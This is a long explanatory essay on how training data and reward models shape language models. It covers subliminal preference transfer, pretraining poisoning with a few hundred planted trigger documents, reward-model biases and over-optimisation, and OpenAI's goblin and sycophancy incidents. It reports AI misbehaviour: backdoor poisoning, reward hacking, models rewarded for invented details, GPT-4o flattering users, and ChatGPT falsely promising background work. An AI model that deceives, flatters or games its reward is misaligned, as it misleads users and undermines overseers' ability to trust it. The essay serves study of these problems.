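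Someone who read the 10,000 sequences would have predicted that the student would get slightly better at continuing number sequences. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's sequences from the control's. Given one of each, it would pick the teacher's 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A more complex classifier might be more accurate, but a person reading the sequences would have no chance of telling them apart.

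Shortening the numbers strengthened the effect for every animal except the panda, although Van der Weijden and colleagues had expected it to weaken the effect by leaving less room for a hidden signal. With Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model, a student whose teacher preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of answers, against 0.06 per cent for the control. But students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral, a French model, showed almost no effect. The researchers could not rerun the main GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues had used.

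Researchers still dispute how the signal travels. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the instruction to love owls has much the same effect as adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's activations. The vector makes the teacher favour owls and also changes which numbers it produces, in ways peculiar to that model. A student with the same weights can best imitate those numbers by learning roughly the same vector, so it comes to favour owls too. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher, its numbers passed on almost none of the liking for owls.

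This account also helps predict which preferences a student will learn. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that the better an animal's vector worked when they added it directly to the model, the more strongly the student learned to prefer that animal. The vectors for four animals had no effect, and no student learned to prefer any of those four. A developer could in principle run this test before training, but would have to know which trait to test for.

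Sceptics of the effect have focused on the method of fine-tuning. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instruction at the top of the conversation. One student model learned from numbers produced by a teacher model that favoured wolves, under an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers in tests with that instruction, but in only 0.9 per cent when the instruction called it Qwen. A developer who tested the student only under the second instruction would have concluded that the training had no effect.

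Van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so their replication doesn't answer this objection. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) partly answer it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained all the weights of a very small model, Pythia-160M, and the preference still transferred. For GPT-4.1, Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI has not published how its fine-tuning service worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the original result depended on LoRA, though OpenAI presumably can.

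*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that teacher and student must start from the same weights, since otherwise the student would not connect the same numbers with the same preference. Tang and colleagues also tested this claim. In the Pythia experiments, 97 per cent of students with the same base model as their teacher showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent did, and the median rise among them was 0.8 points. Sharing a base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes the transfer much more likely and much stronger. The researchers had to train some of the models for this comparison themselves, because they found that a public set of models released as having different starting weights in fact had the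 same ones.

The effect depended less on a shared base model when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, including from one generation of Qwen to another. Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use this kind of training. They also mention two other groups that passed preferences between model families through ordinary prose, after filtering out references to the preference.

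Nearly all of this research concerns favourite animals, and the most detailed work used models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. No one knows whether a complicated trait, such as a habit of hiding mistakes, would persist through the many stages of real training.

### A few hundred planted documents

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a few bad documents matter less in pretraining, where they are mixed with billions of good ones, than in fine-tuning, where datasets are small. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They gave the larger models more text, as developers usually do. In each training set they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the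 model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the dataset, and the team found the same pattern in smaller experiments with a different behaviour and in fine-tuning.

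Unlike the number sequences, these documents would have looked strange to anyone who opened one, but they were hard to find. A person reading 30 million words a year would need about 6,500 years to read the largest training set, and would have roughly a 4 per cent chance of finding a planted document in the first year. Even if she found one, she might not have worried, because the web is full of broken pages. An expert with a complete list of the 250 might also have dismissed them as too few to matter, because earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus. One of those studies used 0.1 per cent, which would have required about 600 times as much planted text.

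Souly and colleagues chose simple behaviours that are easy to measure, and they acknowledge that more complicated ones may take more documents. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier findings on that as inconclusive. Their largest training set had 260 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of Qwen3's, so applying the result to today's biggest models is an extrapolation.

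### Ignorance of contents and ignorance of effects

Developers may not know what is in the training data, or what the data will do to the model. Reading more of the data, or using better software to count and search it, helps with the first problem and would have exposed the planted documents and the security holes. But researchers had to train models and compare them with controls to learn that 250 planted documents are enough for a large model as well as a small one, and that insecure code can affect a model's opinions about humanity.

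Developers' ignorance of how text affects a model supports premise 1 of the "nothing new" reply better than the existence of text nobody has read. These researchers had all the data in front of them, so neither secrecy nor a shortage of readers explains their ignorance. Developers' other knowledge is still useful. For the number sequences, the most useful fact is which model generated them, since the risk is greatest when the student shares that model's weights. Developers can know this if they keep records, though nobody could work it out by reading the numbers. Cloud and colleagues similarly suggest, in a passage quoted in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, that safety evaluations may need to cover the origins of models and data as well as behaviour. The Qwen Team knows which models wrote its synthetic text, but it could find out what that text did to the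 later models only by experiment.

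## How a reward model is learned, and what it turns out to reward

Developers commission the data for a reward model, unlike the text they take from the web. They choose the requests, hire the raters, write the raters' instructions and end up with perhaps a hundred thousand comparisons, few enough for a small team to read. They may still not know what the finished reward model rewards, because it can predict the raters' choices well while scoring answers on something other than what the raters were asked to look for.

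### From comparisons to a score

The developers show raters two answers to the same request and record which one each rater prefers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, note that developers write guidelines on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, which crowdworkers then interpret. The reward model itself begins as a copy of a language model. Its developers swap the part that predicts the next token for one that outputs a single number, the score *r*, and train it to predict the raters' choices. The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

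P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If A and B have the same score, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance. If A scores 1 point more than B, A's chance is 73 per cent, and with a gap of 2 points it is 88 per cent. Training uses the same penalty, or loss, as pretraining, applied here to the rater's choice instead of the next token:

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

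If the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the average loss for that pair is lowest when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1 point.

The gap therefore reflects how often raters choose A, not how much better they think it is. A single score also means nothing on its own, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a question would leave the predictions unchanged.

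### Four pairs and three explanations

Suppose a very small set of comparisons looks like this:

| Request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra, which was a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. | Sydney. |
| How many legs does a spider have? | Eight, which is two more than an insect has. | Six. |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot, which was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans. | Jane Austen. |
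| Is a whale a fish? | No, it is a mammal that breathes air and feeds its young on milk. | Yes. |

The raters presumably chose the correct answers, but every correct answer is also the longer one. A reward model could therefore give 2 points for accuracy alone, 2 for length alone, or 1 for each. In all three cases the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the formula gives it an 88 per cent chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.13 per pair. Nobody can tell from the data which of these rules the reward model has learned, even with four million more pairs like these.

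The rules give different predictions for a new request. When asked for the capital of Canada, one model answers "Ottawa" and another answers "Toronto, the country's largest city and its main financial centre". The accuracy rule gives "Ottawa" an 88 per cent chance of being the preferred answer, the length rule gives it 12 per cent, and the mixed rule gives it 50 per cent.

In real comparisons, raters sometimes choose the shorter answer, which helps to separate length from accuracy. But answers also differ in tone, layout, confidence and agreement with the user, and good answers tend to have several of these features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results showing that many different reward functions can explain the same preferences, however large the sample. Developers can collect pairs that separate two features, as in the Canadian example,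 but they have to think of the features first. Even if they read every comparison, they would not know which of the possible explanations the reward model had learned.

### Training hard against an imperfect score

Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards whatever answers the reward model scores highest, including those it overrates. A reward model that agrees with raters most of the time may therefore not be good enough.

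Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which stood for what people really want.

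In the simplest version, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. With a larger *n*, the chosen answers move further from what the model would ordinarily write. The researchers measured this distance, *d*, as the square root of a standard statistic called KL divergence, which for this method equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score followed the curve

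*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. At first the gold score rises because the proxy is mostly right. It peaks at *d* = α/2β and then falls, even as the proxy's own score continues to rise, and by the formula all of the improvement is gone at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula, *d*(α − β log *d*).

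Gao and colleagues derived the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per request, and it still held with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A common safeguard penalises the language model for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting point, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

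Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They had a reward model with 70 billion weights label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on them. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, the improvement grows roughly in proportion to

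√min(log *M*, *K*)

The smaller of *K* and log *M* sets the limit. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the attainable improvement by a factor of only about 1.4. Letting *K* grow faster than log *M* brings no further improvement and risks over-optimisation. The rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their experiments.

Overoptimization also occurs when developers train directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, as Olmo 3's developers did in one stage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in answer quality and may have made it worse.

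Developers can use these formulas to estimate how far to optimize a model against the proxy before its true score starts to fall, which is evidence that they are not simply guessing. But in the two studies with gold scores, another reward model stood in for people, so the researchers could measure the true score at any time, which nobody can do in real training. The formulas also predict how much a model will lose by exploiting the proxy's errors, but they don't identify those errors.

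### What researchers found in existing reward models

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, tested a small open reward model on the data it had been trained on, a public set of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic. In 26 per cent of them, the model gave the higher score to the answer that the human rater had rejected.

That figure is not an error rate, because some of the raters' choices were doubtful. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the pairs, and it agreed with the rater on only 34 per cent of those that the reward model got "wrong" both before and after training on this dataset, compared with 86 per cent of those it got right both times. The reward model had learned much of what its developers intended, along with some things they had not intended. Revel and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo to label the answers for 19 features, and calculated how much each feature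 added to the score. Being harmless raised the score by 2.09 points after training on the comparisons, whereas before training it had lowered the score by 0.85 points.

Reward models repeatedly learn several unintended lessons. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models, four at or near the top of the public rankings and one older model.

- *Agreement with the user.* The researchers kept only questions for which the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models now scored agreement with the user above the correct answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases.
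- *Confidence.* They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five also gave higher scores to wrong answers stated plainly than to the same wrong answers with a note of doubt.
- *Length.* On school maths problems, the older model favoured long-winded correct answers. Several of the newer ones had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.
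- *Position and style.* Scores depended on where the correct option stood in a list. They were also weakly correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models.

The length result is the most instructive because the newer models' developers knew about the old bias and selected their data to remove it, but overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues looked for faults that people already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search for unsuspected faults and ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model in a leading ranking of reward models. A language model reads a batch of answers with their scores and proposes features that might be raising the scores. Other language models rewrite answers to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions,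 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for a human judge, picks the better one. The search keeps the features that raise the score but make the answer worse, generates variations on them and repeats the process.

The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which were confirmed on new requests. The oddest was that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words instead of one. The search found this by accident, after a response with a typing error led it to try repeated words and then extra spacing.

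More worryingly, when asked about events that never happened, answers scored higher if they included invented details. The search had found that quotations from named officials raised the score, so the researchers tested invented details in general. Adding them raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, which is equivalent, by the preference formula, to predicting that 93 per cent of raters would choose the version with inventions. The judge preferred that version only 16 per cent of the time.

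Wang and colleagues studied one family of reward models, and they point out that a language model trained against it might never learn these habits. A model that never writes triple spaces, for example, cannot be rewarded for them. Training could more easily reinforce invented details, since language models often produce those unprompted.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. One model's highest-scoring tokens included "love", "wonder" and "hope", but "blacks" and "pathologist" scored near the bottom, among words for murder and rape.

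The reward models tended to give low scores to words for groups of people, including Jews and homosexuals. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. The four-pair example suggests how this could happen. If such words appear mostly in abusive answers that raters reject, the comparisons don't show whether the raters objected to the word or the abuse. Similar reward models, even from the same developer, also produced very different rankings, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing another.

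In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, an overlapping team (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced some of these differences to the pretrained models on which the reward models were built. They gave ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. They then looked at how the models ranked 263 words that psychologists associate with either agency, such as "success", or communion, such as "friends". For the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The differences were of medium size, 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. One developer had trained a reward model on each base using the same preference comparisons, and the top answer was "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

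The pretrained language models already showed the same contrast. The team compared Llama and Gemma models of various sizes in 21 combinations, and in every one Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love". They also trained their own reward models on both bases, using the same data and settings for each. The difference was "surprisingly durable" when they varied the source and amount of data.

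Single words are a crude test of values, and a preference for freedom over love is not obviously a fault. But the preference did not come from the raters, and nobody could find it by reading their comparisons. To know what a reward model rewards, its developers would also need to know what its base model learned from trillions of tokens of text.

### Why a fix can move the problem

Once developers have found a bias, they can try to remove it. Fein and colleagues located the direction in a reward model's activations that separates, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and removed that component before the model computed the score. This reduced the biases for length, confidence and position. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1 per cent to 69.3 per cent at worst. The method did not work for agreement with the user, because it made a reward model less likely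 to favour answers that agreed with users when they were right, as well as when they were mistaken.

Lamparth and colleagues show that successfully fixing one flaw in a reward can cause other problems. They trained a small Llama model against the same Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues searched, and subtracted points for every token in the answer. The answers became shorter, as intended, but training raised the score in another way, by making the model express more confidence. The model also got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its multiple-choice scores did not change. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

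Standard tests would miss this. Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but the problem appears in the new answers that a language model learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed collection can show whether a repair removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected, even if the tester knows the true reward. Testers can tell the difference by optimising against the repaired reward model and measuring several features of the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was permanently gone.

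### Looking inside the reward model

In principle, a reward model should be easier to analyze than a chatbot because it outputs a single number. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) adapts tools for studying ordinary language models to work on reward models. The last step in a typical reward model is a weighted sum of a few thousand activations, so researchers can split the score exactly into contributions from each component of the network.

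This exact breakdown explains very little. Nadaf also measured each component's effect by replacing its activity during a preferred answer with its activity during a rejected one and recording how the score changed. The correlation between ranking components by contribution and ranking them by measured effect was −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in the other. It would be close to 1 if the components with the largest contributions also had the largest effects. One plausible reason for the mismatch is that other components compensate when one is disturbed. This is a single-author study of two models of the same size and type, so it is too early to say that the method fails in general. But it does show that a developer could break a score down exactly without learning which components produced it.

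Another approach is to build a reward model from named parts. ArmoRM, one of the two models that Nadaf examined, first produces 19 separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and verbosity. A small network then sets how much each score counts for the request at hand. Each score is labelled with the quality that the developers trained it to predict, which may not be all that it measures. If honest answers in the ratings are usually safe too, a score labelled "honesty" may partly measure safety, for the same reason that accuracy and length were inseparable in the four pairs. The label is accurate only if the score still follows honesty when an answer is honest but unsafe, or safe but dishonest. Ordinary comparisons seldom include such answers, so a score may pass a test based on ordinary comparisons and fail one that includes them.

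### Rewards that people can read

Defenders of current practice can fairly reply that these faults are known because people could find them. A reward model can score 128,000 one-word answers, repeatedly if needed, which no human rater would do. Wang and colleagues' search requires only the ability to submit answers and read the scores, and they recommend such audits as a routine step. Much of what people don't know about reward models is therefore something they could find out by testing them. A search can confirm a bias, but it cannot show that none remain. Wang and colleagues found confirmed or candidate biases in 7 of the 20 topics they searched, and they expect that there are more.

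Developers also rely less on learned scores than they used to. For mathematics and much programming, a short program can check the answer, and a person can read that program in full. This avoids the biases a reward model learns, but it does not fully determine what the language model learns. Training makes every feature of the correct attempts more likely, including their length, their tone and any lucky shortcut, because the check does not identify which features made the answer right. The check can also miss errors that its tests don't cover, so code can pass every test and still be wrong. Other tasks, such as giving advice on a divorce, can't be checked this way.

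For requests of that sort, developers can write down criteria and have a language model apply them. This makes it much clearer what they wanted and why than relying on raters' unstated standards. But the model still has to interpret a criterion such as "is respectful without being evasive", and how it turns that criterion into a score depends on its learned weights. Lamparth and colleagues state their theory for scores from written criteria and automatic checks as well as for reward models trained on comparisons, but their training experiment used only the last of these.

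### The laboratories' own reward models

Nearly all of these findings come from reward models that anyone can download. Most have 8 billion weights or fewer, and the largest that Christian, Kirk and colleagues tested has 27 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can afford larger reward models, more comparisons and better-paid raters, and may have found and fixed every fault described here.

The general problems are more likely than the particular faults to appear in other developers' reward models. The preference formula cannot separate features that always occur together, whoever uses it. Any reward model that starts from a pretrained language model could inherit something from it. OpenAI's researchers were the first to measure over-optimisation in this way. The flattering ChatGPT update of 2025 shows that a leading laboratory can miss a bias in its rewards until after release.

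However, there is no reason to expect a reward model at Anthropic to score triple spaces highly. Open reward models differ so much that a fault in one is weak evidence of the same fault in another, and even weaker evidence of it in a much larger model trained on private data. A laboratory could learn from these papers which tests to run on its own reward model, but not what the results would be.

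## Two faulty rewards that developers traced after release

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which its rewards changed ChatGPT in ways the company did not intend. In one, the models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and in the other, a model flattered its users. Both times, OpenAI looked for the cause after releasing the model, and its accounts describe how staff investigated.

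### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. In one example from Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), ChatGPT told a user that ovens "are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's staff did not find the increase especially alarming.

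A few months later, employees and users noticed a much bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time the staff looked at which users were getting responses that mentioned goblins. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and each choice added a standing instruction before the conversation. The instruction for the Nerdy personality was to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been more evenly spread if the models had picked up a trend from the internet.

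The instruction explained some of this, since a model told to be playful will use odd metaphors. But references to goblins seemed to increase with each release, so the staff suspected that something in the personality training was amplifying them.

### Comparing answers to the same task

The staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help compare answers the model produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, it scored the answers with either word higher than those without.

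Comparing answers within a task matters because some tasks lead to more mentions of goblins than others. A request for a fairy tale might get both more creatures and higher scores than a request for a tax calculation, even if mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward. The 76.2 per cent is the share of datasets in which creature words were associated with higher scores. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were.

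The comparison does not show that the goblins themselves raised the scores, though, because answers with goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI does not mention a test like Wang and colleagues' rewriting of answers, which would have separated the effect of the goblins from that of the jokes around them. Training on that reward would make goblins more common either way, so this matters little for finding their source. But OpenAI traced the habit to a reward without explaining why answers with goblins scored higher.

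Before Codex was involved, people had noticed the words, connected them with the Nerdy personality and guessed that training was responsible. Codex then helped compare large numbers of training outputs, which would have been slow by hand. OpenAI does not say how much of the analysis Codex did or how the staff checked the result.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. Staff tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the instruction, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions of goblins had doubled from 10 to 20 per thousand answers with the instruction, they might have risen from 1 to 2 per thousand without it. OpenAI took this as evidence that the habit had carried over from the Nerdy training. The same weights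 produce both kinds of answer, so an adjustment that makes goblins more likely in one can do the same in the other.

Developers also reuse a model's answers as training data, and OpenAI describes how this can turn a small habit into a larger one:

1. The developers reward a playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn a high reward contain a distinctive verbal tic, such as a goblin.
3. The model uses the tic more often in its later attempts.
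4. The developers include some of those attempts in the examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns to imitate the examples and uses the tic even more readily.

The fourth step matters most for the spread. During reinforcement learning, mentioning a goblin earned extra reward only under the Nerdy instruction, but supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the whole example, including the goblin. If the developers save the answer without the instruction, they teach the model to mention goblins in ordinary conversation.

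OpenAI has better evidence for some of these steps than for others. The comparison of answers supports the first two, and the rising counts during training support the third. For the fourth, staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were justified. The fifth step is the least certain. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, as one would expect from the loop, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. But OpenAI does not report training the same model without those examples, so we can't tell from its account how much of the increase came from reusing them.

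### A fix that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause.

Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin. OpenAI instructed Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Wired found the instruction and reported it on 28 April 2026, a day before OpenAI explained it.

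An instruction of this kind suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back. OpenAI's post gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the fix, so it does not show whether removing the reward and filtering the data were enough to eliminate the habit.

### The flattering update of April 2025

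A year earlier, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's personality feel more intuitive and effective. It combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

One change was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

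A small example with invented scores shows how that can happen when the developers add up several rewards:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 6 | 4 |
| User-feedback reward | 3 | 6 |
| Total if feedback counts half | 7.5 | 7 |
| Total if feedback counts fully | 9 | 10 |

The frank answer still scores higher on the main reward, but once feedback has its full weight, training pushes the model towards flattery. Someone who inspected only the main reward would find nothing wrong. OpenAI has not published the real reward weights. It suspects that the memory feature also made the flattery worse in some cases.

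### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the update liked it. None of the release checks measured flattery.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers had made many candidate versions, and that the one known internally as HH did best with users, who were also more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. It pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised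 users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag flattery, although some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss flattery. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, some people at OpenAI understood the fault before release, and the company's account makes their warning sound vaguer than it was. Either way, OpenAI chose users' approval over the testers' doubts and released the update, which it has since called the wrong decision.

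The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

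On the same Monday, teams met to review the components of HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that the last couple of updates had this problem. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones, and did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August. The flattery was a much more serious fault than the goblins. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though their reporting does not establish how many of these the flattery caused.

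### The five questions

OpenAI could say why it had chosen each reward. The Nerdy reward supported a personality that users could select, and the other drew on what users thought of the answers. OpenAI knew less about which outputs the rewards scored highly, especially for the Nerdy reward, whose effect on mentions of goblins it discovered only by comparing outputs.

Developers failed to predict either problem, but their failure to predict the flattery is less excusable. A reviewer would probably not have thought to raise the risk of goblins, but flattery was a known risk. A researcher had written about "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for the problem in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged flattery, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. A test like Anthropic's would probably have given them a warning they could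 not dismiss as a matter of taste.

OpenAI took months to find the cause of the goblins, eventually using a comparison of outputs that pointed to one reward. It had an explanation for the flattery within days, but the evidence for it is weaker. OpenAI called that explanation an early assessment and said that each of several changes may have contributed, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a single cause. Retraining the model with one change left out at a time would help to show which changes contributed, but neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention anyone doing so.

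Restoring an old version of a model is a quick and reliable repair if a good one exists, but in April 2025 the most recent old version had the same fault. Removing a faulty reward helps only models that have not yet been trained with it, as the goblins in GPT-5.5 showed. OpenAI also added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions.

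### What the investigators relied on

OpenAI's investigators used process understanding and the records that go with it, and didn't have to work out how the weights produce mentions of goblins. They had a list of separate reward signals and knew the purpose of each. If OpenAI had kept only the total score of every answer, Codex could have shown that goblins went with higher totals, but not which reward was responsible. The investigators also had outputs from users' conversations, reinforcement learning and the fine-tuning data, which they could divide by personality, model and task.

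Developers also needed people to notice that the behaviour was odd. OpenAI says that an ordinary bug usually causes a test score to collapse or a training measurement to jump suddenly, and that the goblins caused neither. The researcher who asked for "goblin" to be included on the list of words to check was relying on a sense that something was strange. The testers who thought HH felt off also relied on their own judgement, even though its measured results were good.

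### Faults that users would not notice

Both faults were easy to see once people were using the models, because anyone could count the mentions of goblins and users posted screenshots of ridiculous praise. A reward that made the model slightly too quick to declare code finished would be harder to notice. There would be no single word to search for, and users might blame themselves for the bugs.

OpenAI has started to look for less obvious faults. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models read past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours.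 Users seemed not to have noticed some of the faults. But the search starts with conversations in which users became unhappy, so it is badly suited to finding a fault that pleases them, as HH did in the A/B tests.

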